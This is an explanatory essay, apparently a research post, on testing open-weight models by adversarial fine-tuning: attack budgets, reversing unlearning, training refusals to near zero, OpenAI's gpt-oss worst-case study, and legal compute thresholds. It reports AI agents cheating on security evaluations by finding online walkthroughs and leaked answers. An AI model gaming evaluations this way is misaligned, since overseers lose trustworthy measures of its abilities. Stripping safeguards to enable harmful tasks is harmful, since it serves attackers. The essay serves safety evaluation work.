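The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. In a typical example, a model made with a method called representation rerouting scored 26% without an attack, 28% under the best prompt attack and 66% under the best tampering attack. Fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

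One unlearning method, TAR, resisted attacks much better, and the best attack raised the model's score only from 28% to 36%. But TAR had badly damaged the model's ability to write, so the model would have been of little use.

On the original Llama model, which had not unlearned anything, prompting raised the score to 75%, slightly higher than the 71% reached by tampering. This fits the pattern in the agent results that further training adds most when a model has hidden or undeveloped abilities, and little when its abilities are already easy to reach.

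Che and colleagues studied only one small model, and they recovered knowledge it had learned before they suppressed it. Their result therefore applies most directly to an assistant trained to refuse agent tasks. A model that had never learned to act would probably need more than 16 steps. Golubev and colleagues needed thousands of transcripts and then reinforcement learning. In both cases, failing to get agent behaviour by prompting is weak evidence about what fine-tuning would produce. Yet when Casper and colleagues surveyed leading open-weight models, they knew of only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

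### What the shipped model's results are still good for

A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their models' risks if they don't test versions trained for dangerous tasks. A commenter who was involved in early work on testing for these risks in 2022 recalls warning that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. That criticism is fair when a developer presents a low score as proof that a model is safe to release, but it is too harsh for tests of shipped models in general.

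Many people will use the model without modifying it. A company that connects an assistant to its file system to answer questions about old contracts, for example, needs to know whether the assistant will delete or rewrite files that nobody asked it to touch. A version that evaluators have trained to act would be a poor guide to this. Such accidents can be severe if the model has access to something important, so the claim that severe harm depends on modified versions is much stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents.

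If the shipped model can already carry out a dangerous task, an attacker does not need to fine-tune it, and the developer can reconsider the release without paying for further training. A low score is less informative, because fine-tuning might still give the model that ability.

Evaluators can learn more from a low score by looking at why the attempts failed. Golubev and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's main problem was badly formatted commands, which an attacker could probably fix with fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues found that the two strongest base models in their study often tested their changes, but made a valid new edit after a failed test only about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% for the post-trained versions. A model that already edits and tests code, but often fails to revise its work after a failed test, has less to learn than one that never finds the right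 file.

A model's success rate over repeated attempts is another clue to what fine-tuning could achieve. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fixed only 11.4% of bugs on the first attempt but 31% within ten attempts (pass@10), so it could already solve many of the tasks it usually failed. Its pass@10 was not an upper limit on what training could achieve, since the final agent fixed 39% in one attempt. Qin and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a pass@8 of 56%, above the post-trained version's 49% in one attempt. But for MiMo-V2.5, the post-trained version reached 74% in one attempt, above the base version's pass@8 of 59%.

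### Missing knowledge and missing agency

Tests of the shipped model may be more reliable when they look for dangerous knowledge, provided the developer kept that knowledge out of the training data from the start. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed material on biological threats from the pre-training data, and the models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Che and colleagues, by contrast, reversed unlearning in 16 steps or fewer. So if a model scores badly on questions about viruses, it matters a great deal whether it never learned the subject or learned it and had it suppressed.

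Filtering training data does not always work. It seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss made little difference. Filtering may also be a poor fit for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Agency should usually be easier to restore than knowledge of a dangerous subject, because the training material is harmless and widely available. Nobody has much reason to withhold a record of an agent fixing a software bug. The datasets behind *Agent Data Protocol* contain more than 1.3 million examples in total, and adapting the whole collection to a new scaffold took an average of 77 lines of code. Detailed material on a dangerous subject may be much harder to find, although Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

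An attacker who restores a model's agency may also recover some of the missing knowledge. In one of the filtering experiments, a model that knew almost nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper in its prompt. An agent that had to find such documents itself might search badly, as people do in fields they know nothing about, but Casper and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this in large models. So a developer relying on a gap in a model's knowledge would be wise to train it as an agent, give it a search tool and test it again.

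## How large a budget to assume

To measure reachable capability, evaluators must first decide how much an attacker can spend. In published work, one group of researchers assumed less than $36 of computing time, while OpenAI assumed at least $1 million. A model could easily look harmless on the smaller budget but dangerous on the larger one.

### What a budget consists of

Computing power for training is the easiest part of a budget to price, because anyone can rent chips by the hour, but it is not always the largest part. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material on biological threats from a model's training data, then tried to teach the model the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. An attack took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips, which costs roughly $150 at $4.50 per chip-hour. The training text came from an existing research collection, whose makers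 had spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and accompanying tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data will be a bigger obstacle than chips for anyone trying to teach a model dangerous biology.

Data for training agents is cheaper, since researchers have already published large collections of transcripts. Reinforcement learning tasks are plentiful for software repair, but someone training an agent to move through company networks might first have to build realistic practice networks.

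An attacker has to know how to train models and may also need to know the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code and expertise to run thousands. Skill in machine learning is therefore more of an entry requirement than something that must grow with the size of the job. Knowledge of the subject is harder to do without. OpenAI's researchers noted that assembling some of their biology training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

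Attackers usually have more time than evaluators. When OpenAI asked outside experts to review its plans for testing gpt-oss, it would consider only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, according to METR, one of the reviewers. People who download a model can keep working on it for years. Evaluators can make up some of the difference by renting more chips, but extra chips don't help much when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

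The last component is the computing power used to run the agent. An attacker pays for training once but pays to run the agent each time it is used. An attacker with thousands of targets can spread the cost of training across all of them, while one with a single target may do better to spend the whole budget on repeated attempts.

### What eight chip-hours bought

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker could gain from 8 hours on an H100 chip. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming, in an existing scaffold for security tasks. The agent had to solve exercises from a high-school capture-the-flag competition, each of which requires finding a hidden piece of text by, for example, breaking a code or taking a program apart. The researchers discarded 10 unsolvable exercises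 and kept 54 for practice and 36 for the final test. With up to 20 rounds of interaction per attempt, the unmodified agent had an average success rate of 0.58 on the test exercises.

The imaginary attacker had no stronger model to imitate and no expert advice, only a signal that showed whether an answer was correct. Wei and colleagues wanted any improvement to come from the model itself, because outside help would make it unclear how much of the risk the model had contributed. They tried five ways to improve the agent:

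- repeated sampling, which starts the task again after each failure;
- longer attempts, with more rounds of interaction before the agent has to stop;
- prompt refinement, in which the model reads the record of a failed attempt and notes what to stop doing and what to try next time;
- self-training, which fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts;
- workflow refinement, in which the model redesigns the scaffold's procedure and tests each version on the practice exercises.

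Prompt refinement worked best. Within the 8-hour budget, it raised the success rate from 58% to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. It cost less than $36 and left the weights unchanged. The budget was enough for up to 15 rounds of refinement or up to 33 plain repeats. With longer attempts of 50 rounds each, the budget allowed the attacker only 5 attempts, and the agent often got stuck issuing the same command.

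Self-training also helped, though less. One run through the practice exercises produced 33 successful transcripts. After five training passes over these, the model beat the original on the test exercises with either one attempt or several. After ten passes, its attempts were more alike, so it gained less from trying again. The whole process took 7.1 chip-hours (1.68 to collect the transcripts, 4.30 to train on them and 1.12 to test the result), which left little compute for repeated attempts.

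The 40% gain overstates how much better the agent became. It compares a single attempt by the original agent with the chance of success over many attempts, and even an unchanged agent does better with more tries. This distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who can retry freely. The test was also small. It used one model and only 36 exercises, so each exercise was worth nearly 3 percentage points.

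A model that passes a test of non-agency would start from a much worse position than this one. If it succeeded at only 2% of the practice exercises, one run through all 54 would produce about one successful transcript. Collecting 33 would take about 30 runs and cost roughly $230 at the same rates. Most would probably come from the same few easy exercises, so the model would learn less from them. Prompt refinement might also work badly, since the advice would come from the same model that failed. An attacker would do better to train the model on transcripts from a stronger model, which Wei and colleagues excluded from their experiment.

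### Whether the attacker can try again

Repeated sampling and prompt refinement both require that the attacker can return to the starting point after a failure. Wei and colleagues use "non-stateful" for targets that allow this, such as a stolen file of scrambled passwords. An attacker cannot reset a stateful target, such as a login page that locks the account after several wrong guesses, so Wei and colleagues measure success on these targets by pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

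Against a stateful target, an attacker can still give the agent more rounds, but this stopped helping at 40 rounds, after 2.53 chip-hours. The other options are to train the model or improve its workflow beforehand. Both use up much of a small budget, since the attacker has to collect practice tasks and check whether each change helped. Wei and colleagues conclude that the main danger from a small budget comes from what an attacker does while the agent is running, and that this mostly requires a target that can be reset.

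The two cases overlap in practice. An attacker can study a company's systems, build a copy and practise on it before making one real attempt. The quality of the copy then matters more than the number of attempts the real target allows. Evaluators could estimate this risk by training an agent on one set of practice systems and giving it a single attempt at each of several new ones.

For targets that can be reset, Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and the rounds per attempt until the score stops rising, and showing that it has stopped. A fixed limit, such as ten attempts, might be well short of that point.

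### From $36 to $1 million

OpenAI assumed a much stronger attacker when it tested gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect data on the dangerous subject and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

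Wei and colleagues' figures work out to $4.50 per H100-hour. At that price, $1 million buys about 222,000 H100-hours, or 28,000 times their budget of 8 H100-hours. A seven-figure sum could be nearly $10 million, which would buy almost 280,000 times their budget. An attacker would use up 222,000 H100-hours in a little over nine days with 1,000 rented chips, or in nearly five months with 64.

Some serious agent training falls between these budgets. At the same price, the 9,200 H100-hours that Together AI used to train DeepSWE would cost about $41,000, or roughly 4% of OpenAI's minimum. Evaluators who stopped at $36 would miss gains like DeepSWE's 19-point improvement on software repair.

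Wei and colleagues chose a very small budget to show that even a little computing matters, while OpenAI wanted to estimate the worst case. A dangerous result at $36 is alarming because almost anyone could reproduce it, but a harmless result at that budget is weak evidence of safety. A harmless result at $1 million is fairly reassuring if the evaluators were competent, while a dangerous one has to be weighed against how few people could spend that much.

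### Choosing a budget by type of attacker

OpenAI describes a plausible attacker and works out what that person could afford. The type of attacker depends on the danger. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk concerns help for novices, whereas the company expects most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced groups that use AI to expand their operations. A single budget for all dangers would probably be too large for some and too small for others.

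METR asked OpenAI to state its assumptions about attackers with few resources, including their computing power, skill and access to data. OpenAI responded with the description above, of an attacker with considerable resources. Assuming such an attacker is cautious, but it does not show how much of the danger would remain on a hobbyist's budget.

The person who fine-tunes a model may not be the person who uses it to cause harm, so evaluators worried about novices should not assume that a novice does the training. They could assume a skilled trainer with a large training budget, then test whether someone with little knowledge and a small budget for running the fine-tuned model could use it.

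The main weakness of this method is that it depends on guesses about attackers' funds and intentions. Evaluators cannot observe either for most attackers, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers cannot control them. Writing the guess down at least lets other people dispute it.

### Legal compute thresholds

Lawmakers have had to decide how much someone can modify a model before it counts as a new one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) at a cost above $100 million, according to AGORA's archived copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

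The bill also gave developers duties toward derivatives of their models, including some fine-tuned copies. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covers only fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million. But the bill separately required developers to explain how their tests assessed the risks of changes made after training, including fine-tuning, new tools and the removal of safeguards.

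*SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes an earlier draft of the bill that used a relative limit of 25% of the computing power used to train the original model. The European Commission's later *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose a similar rule, under which a company that modifies someone else's model should normally become its legal provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold should be a third of 10^25 operations for a model that poses what the EU calls systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

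Comparing these limits with attackers' budgets requires converting operations into chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues measured an average of 558 trillion operations per second on each H100 while training their models from scratch. Fine-tuning often uses chips less efficiently, so the legal limits in this table could take more hours to reach than this rate implies.

| Budget or limit | H100-hours | Cost at $4.50 an hour |
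|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' budget | 8 | $36 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack | 34 (on H200s) | $150 |
| Together AI's training of DeepSWE | 9,200 | $41,000 |
| EU limit for a model trained with 10^23 operations | 17,000 | $75,000 |
| OpenAI's assumed attacker, at the minimum | 222,000 | $1 million |
| EU limit for a model trained with 10^25 operations | 1.7 million | $7.5 million |
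| SB 1047's fine-tuning limit | 15 million | $67 million |

At these prices, someone could spend six times SB 1047's $10 million minimum on fine-tuning without reaching its limit on operations. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission likewise expects most fine-tuning to fall below the EU limit. These rules decide who is legally responsible for a modified model and were not meant to mark the point at which a modification becomes dangerous. Wei and colleagues' small budget is nearly two million times smaller than the Californian limit.

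The Commission's reasoning is still relevant to evaluators. It justifies the one-third limit partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the systemic risk. This suggests that a developer should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

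A relative limit has a drawback as an assumption about attackers, because their budgets don't grow with the size of the model they download. A third of the original compute costs $75,000 for one model in the table and $7.5 million for another, and the same criminal group might be able to afford only the first. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing power, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models unequally.

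### Counting steps and tokens

Researchers who study resistance to fine-tuning often describe an attack by the number of training steps (adjustments of the weights) and the number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. These figures do not change with the price of chips, and other researchers can use them to repeat the attack.

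The number of steps is a poor measure of a fine-tuning budget unless the amount of text per step is also given. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used up to about 33,000 tokens per step, while their original training used 4.2 million. All 10,000 steps of the attack therefore covered about as much text as 73 steps of the original training, or less than 0.06% of the original training text. The researchers do not consider 10,000 steps large in absolute terms.

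Steps and tokens are also a poor measure of a reinforcement learning budget. Most of the computing may go into generating attempts, and a single step can include hundreds of them. Two attacks with the same number of steps could need very different amounts of computing if one used tasks with ten commands and the other used tasks with a hundred. Steps and tokens are useful for comparing defences under the same attack, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much money, data and time an attack would take.

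### Reporting results for many budgets

Evaluators can avoid relying on a single figure by reporting how the score changes as the budget grows. Wei and colleagues plotted success against computing cost for each of their five methods, so a reader can pick any budget up to the largest they tested and find the method that did best. If S_m(B) is the score of method m on budget B, then the estimate of reachable capability is

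R̂(B) = the highest S_m(B) among the methods tried.

The best method is likely to change as the budget grows. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, prompt refinement did better than agentic fine-tuning at 8 chip-hours, but fine-tuning might do better at 8,000. A curve that showed only fine-tuning would therefore make the model look safer than it is at small budgets, and a curve that showed only prompting could do so at large budgets.

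Evaluators can get several points on the curve from a single long training run by saving copies of the model along the way. The early copies will tend to underestimate what an attacker could do on a smaller budget, because the first 1% of a $1 million plan is not usually the best way to spend $10,000. Evaluators could correct for this by running a few experiments designed for small budgets. The expensive end of the curve is harder to fill in, and they may have to forecast it instead.

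It helps to give the horizontal axis in chip-hours and list prices separately, so that readers can update the costs later. Evaluators should also state what they supplied without counting it in the budget. Wei and colleagues' curves include computing time but not the work of assembling 54 practice exercises. An attacker who had to build such exercises would need a larger budget than the curves show.

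Someone still has to decide which part of the curve matters for the release. But if the developer publishes the whole curve, people who disagree about the likely attacker can at least use the same results.

### Why a fixed figure goes out of date

The price of renting an H100 rose in 2026, so a given sum bought less training. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that one-year rentals went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The Amazon service that Wei and colleagues used for their estimate charged $5.97 per H100-hour by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. At that price their experiment would cost about $48, and $1 million would buy about 168,000 H100-hours instead of 222,000.

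Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median rental price for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the price for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The newest chips do more work per hour, so hourly prices alone do not show whether training has become more expensive. Developers who state a budget in dollars should therefore give the date, the type of chip and the kind of rental contract.

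Better training methods are probably a larger source of error. Later imitation training, with a much larger model as the teacher, took Qwen3-32B 17 points above DeepSWE's result. Progress elsewhere can therefore increase what a fixed budget achieves. Better models could also reduce the skill an attacker needs. SB 1047 would have required developers to explain how their tests accounted for the possibility that a model could help people modify it.

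Lawmakers expect their compute thresholds to become outdated. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute limits from 2027. The European Commission describes its one-third rule as mainly forward-looking and says it may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for that year. A developer that assumes too small a budget cannot make a similar revision once the model is released.

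A company may also retrain an open-weight model at great expense and publish the new weights. Suppose evaluators assume an attacker with $10,000, and a start-up then spends $5 million turning the model into a capable office assistant and releases the weights. The attacker can fine-tune the start-up's version, and may end up with an agent that would have cost more than $5 million to build from the original. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions about gpt-oss left out a similar case, in which a biology start-up does major retraining and releases the weights for others to build on.

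One reasonable argument for leaving such cases out is that the start-up makes its own decision to release, and can test its model more easily than the original developer could have predicted its behavior. The EU rule gives the start-up some of the responsibility, but only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If regulators apply this limit to each modification separately, several companies in a row could each stay just below it and together change the model a great deal.

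Leaving out commercial-scale budgets is a more serious problem in tests of non-agency than in tests of dangerous biology. Few legitimate companies would pay millions of dollars to make a model better at planning a biological attack, but many would pay to make it a better agent. Evaluators should therefore include at least one budget as large as a commercial company might spend, even if no attacker could afford it.

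### When a large enough budget makes every model an agent

A test that assumes an unlimited fine-tuning budget would count almost any capable language model as an agent. A developer could fairly object that this would condemn useful tools simply because people can train neural networks.

The objection is correct about unlimited budgets, but there is a natural place to stop. Let c(M, s) be the lowest cost of building an agent with score s from the released model M, and c₀(s) the lowest cost of building an equally good agent without M. The release makes such an agent newly affordable to an attacker with budget B only if

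c(M, s) ≤ B < c₀(s).

An attacker with less than c(M, s) cannot build the agent even after the release. An attacker with at least c₀(s) could have built it without the release, although the release may save them money to spend on something else. OpenAI's assumption that the attacker cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch sets a similar upper limit on the budget. The cheapest alternative may be another open-weight model rather than training from scratch, which would lower c₀(s) and narrow the relevant range.

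The same budget can exceed the cost of training one model from scratch and fall far short of that cost for another. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* each took about 15,600 H100-hours to train, or about $70,000 at $4.50 an hour. An attacker with $1 million could train such a model many times over, so its release would hardly matter to them. A model trained with 10^25 operations would cost about $22 million in chip time alone, so releasing it could give the same attacker a model they couldn't afford to train.

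Below the ceiling, the resources needed to turn a model into an agent vary, and a developer can report them. "Not an agent" then means something narrower, for example that a skilled team with 10,000 H100-hours and public training data could not raise the model's score above 20% on a named set of tasks. Others can check that claim by repeating the work or trying a better method.

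## Fine-tuning a model toward agency before release

Once a developer has settled on a budget, it can use some of it to train the model to act as an agent, as an attacker might, and then measure how capable the agent is. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and its study is the main published example from a large developer. The academic paper *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) shows what similar steps can do for a weaker agent. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a model small enough for a home computer, to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account. They wanted a cheap security tool, but evaluators testing a release would follow most of the same steps.

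### Setting tasks aside and removing refusals

Before any training, evaluators choose the tasks for the final score and set them aside. They also need a training set, and a validation set for deciding when to stop training. If any of the final tasks get into the training data, the model may score well only because it remembers the answers.

Some of the final tasks should resemble the training tasks and some should not. Ten of the 12 scenarios in Normann and colleagues' final test involved types of security weakness that the model had practised on, but with different programs, passwords and file locations. The researchers left another type out of training to see whether the model could handle something unfamiliar.

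Next, evaluators remove the model's refusals, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. OpenAI did this with a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model largely kept its scores on general tests. If a model is released as a tool, evaluators might also have to train away replies such as "I can only answer questions", which an ordinary safety test might not count as refusals.

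### Practice environments and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks that a program can score thousands of times. For an agent, each task usually runs on a disposable virtual computer with a command line and an automatic check. Normann and colleagues put a random secret in a file that only an administrator can open, and counted an attempt as a success once the agent could read the secret. The agent had 20 rounds per attempt during training. Evaluators should use the same tools and command format in training and testing. Otherwise, the model could fail just because the format is new to it.

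A model that almost never succeeds must first learn to imitate successful attempts. Normann and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 successful transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much stronger open-weight model. Showing DeepSeek the solution in advance made its transcripts shorter and more often successful, but the model trained on them succeeded in only 65.2% of validation attempts. It succeeded in 73.2% when trained on transcripts in which DeepSeek had to find the solution itself, so evaluators who used only the shorter transcripts would have underestimated what the model could become. The researchers think the unaided transcripts helped more because they showed how to explore and recover from mistakes.

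### Guarding against leaked answers

An agent with a web browser can look up the solution to a published challenge, and a program that checks only the final answer will count this as a success. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes cheating that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its old test transcripts. Some models had found walkthroughs online. Others had crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended weakness. In one case, agents found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. That task came from Cybench, a public set of security challenges that OpenAI used as its validation set for gpt-oss.

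The UK's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested tried to cheat on security evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Cheating does more damage in training than in testing, because training reinforces whatever earned a high score. If the answers are easy to find online, evaluators could end up spending their budget teaching the model to search for answer keys. Its score would then be too high on tasks with leaked answers and too low on tasks without them.

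OpenAI had its model o3 search the web a few times for every site that contained solutions to the challenges, then blocked them all. It also blocked any page that contained the hidden text of a challenge or, in most cases, the challenge's name. Its researchers saw no cheating through the browser. Blocking sites does not help if the model memorised a solution in pre-training, so evaluators should also check how the agent reached its answers. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) did this for six leading models on 240 challenges, using two AI judges to read the transcripts, although one judge was also one of the six models tested.

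### When to stop, and what to add afterwards

A model can keep doing well on its training tasks while getting worse at new ones. Normann and colleagues trained four copies of a model for 1,000 steps, each with a different way of scoring attempts. All four did best on the validation tasks after 200 to 400 steps and then declined. The copy given a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds dropped the most, from 90% to 75%, and often tried familiar attacks before it had looked at the machine. The researchers kept a version from step 300 of another run. Testing only the final version of each copy would have made the model look less capable than it was.

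After training, evaluators add whatever else an attacker would use, such as a better scaffold, search tools and repeated attempts. They then compare the fine-tuned model with the release version under the same conditions. Comparing it with well-known models also helps, because a score of 40% on unfamiliar tasks is hard to interpret by itself.

### OpenAI's biology run

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "High" level of capability in several dangerous fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to that level. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released earlier in 2025 and judged to be below High.

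Researchers trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, letting it browse the web while it worked on each problem. The training data included public biology questions, material from experts, and laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted deliberate mistakes. The researchers added the flawed procedures because, in early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in procedures.

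These percentage scores come from the charts in Wallace and colleagues' paper. The o3 column is for a version with refusals removed and browsing allowed.

| Test | Original gpt-oss | Refusals removed | With browsing | With biology training as well | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | 0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
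| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 |

The original model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. Most of the gain on that test came from removing refusals, and nearly all of the gain on the second came from browsing. The extra biology training added less than five points on every test. On published procedures, the final version still scored well below the median human expert's 42%.

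On the second test, the fine-tuned model scores one point higher than o3 in the paper's text, but o3 scores higher in the paper's chart and in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A one-point difference in either direction would not change the conclusion.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found that the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average. On SecureBio's virology questions, the fully trained version scored 36.4%, while the version with only its refusals removed scored 42.2%. With only 101 questions, the drop may be noise, but it is still a reason for evaluators to test every version they build and report the best score, which may not come from the last version.

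### OpenAI's security run

For the security run, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, including high-school and college levels. The agent had a command line, standard security software and a web browser. The researchers set aside the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also prepared five simulated computer networks where the agent had to combine several steps into a complete operation.

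The training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. Both figures are for pass@12.

Every model, including o3, scored zero on the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's paper implies that some models succeeded with hints, but its model card reports that none did. Either way, a test on which every model scores zero cannot show whether training helped, because an agent that used to fail at the first step and now fails at the fourth would still get zero. Evaluators can detect such progress by also recording how many steps each agent completes.

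The researchers also tried other methods in case reinforcement learning had missed something. They trained the model to imitate successful transcripts from a forerunner of o3, then repeated the training with transcripts that gpt-oss had rephrased. They also had the model propose several commands at each step and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four points. Allowing more attempts raised the score only slowly, and the researchers roughly extrapolated that reaching 75% would take 367 attempts per challenge.

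### Why the security training added so little

Removing refusals and adding a browser had produced much of the gain in biology, but neither helped much with the security tasks. The original model never refused these tasks. Even after training, the agent did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

Wallace and colleagues found that most of the problems in the failed attempts had little to do with security. The agent wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, dropped promising approaches too early, or gave up and guessed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that more training on security tasks made little difference.

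This plausibly explains why the score barely moved, but it also suggests that the researchers could have chosen better training tasks. If the agent mainly lacked persistence and good time management, 264 security puzzles may have been a poor way to teach them, and a broad mixture of long tasks might have worked better. Further reinforcement learning can still improve a trained agent, as Du and colleagues found with software repair. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's best performance because their training data was small and their scaffolds were simple.

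The starting model, gpt-oss, was also already an agent. During post-training, OpenAI had taught it to browse the web, run Python code and call any other tools a programmer describes to it. The released version fixed 62.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

### The category OpenAI left out

OpenAI's framework also covers AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The threshold for High in this category is an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on relevant tasks, such as repairing software and reproducing research papers, both as released and with refusals removed, but did not fine-tune the model to do better at them.

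Wallace and colleagues noted that the model was far from the High level, and they expected further fine-tuning to add little because its original training had already included many software and research tasks. Both reasons are reasonable for gpt-oss, but OpenAI did not test the prediction in the second. The second reason also would not apply to a model whose developer had avoided agent training. For such a model, software and research tasks would be the most important category to test, because they depend more directly on general agency than questions about biology do.

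### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its methods as outside reviewers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, while METR counts eight as implemented and one more as partly addressed. In response to the reviews, OpenAI added training data on mistakes in laboratory procedures and a new test that was not available online. It declined to use a stronger scaffold in every test, saying it had already tried this in some of them and expected little further gain.

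OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for the High level. METR considered this urgent because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests, leaving only the one on published laboratory procedures. The result of that test could therefore matter a great deal, but outsiders could not tell how much. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them.

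METR's complaint applies equally to tests of agency. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on a set of agent tasks from 2% to 35%. A developer that never said what score would make a model count as an agent can call this result harmless, and could have said the same about 50%. Publishing the threshold before the test makes this harder.

METR's review was narrow and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The first results METR saw came from another model, o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments later. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

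### How far models have moved past o3

The comparison with o3 was reassuring in August 2025 because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both biology and security. But by then OpenAI was treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

o3 could not complete even the four simulated networks that OpenAI rated as easy, but models have since become much better at security work. According to Chaos Labs' *Capture the Flag*, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during security evaluations, although the tasks were different from OpenAI's. In Normann and colleagues' test, which covers only one stage of an attack, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 120 attempts, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 99.2%.

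Open-weight models have caught up with o3 in software repair as well. OpenAI reports that o3 scored 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Du and colleagues' version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached 70.4%, although they used a different scaffold. A new model that tested weaker than o3 today would be fairly weak. If a developer instead showed that its model was weaker than a current leading model, that would be much less reassuring than it was in 2025.

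The gpt-oss result is also out of date for gpt-oss itself. OpenAI used a forerunner of o3 as the teacher in its imitation training, and someone who fine-tunes the same weights now can download a stronger teacher. The 2025 study doesn't show how much this would help.

### If the shipped model had never been an agent

OpenAI's small gain in security came from a model that had already had most of the relevant training. The academic project better indicates what could happen with a weaker agent, and its gain was much larger. Qwen3 4B succeeded in 40.8% of attempts within 20 rounds before training, 79.2% after imitation, and 93.3% after reinforcement learning. The original model could already use tools, so it was not a complete non-agent. The set of tasks was also narrow, and there would have been less room to improve on OpenAI's harder ones.

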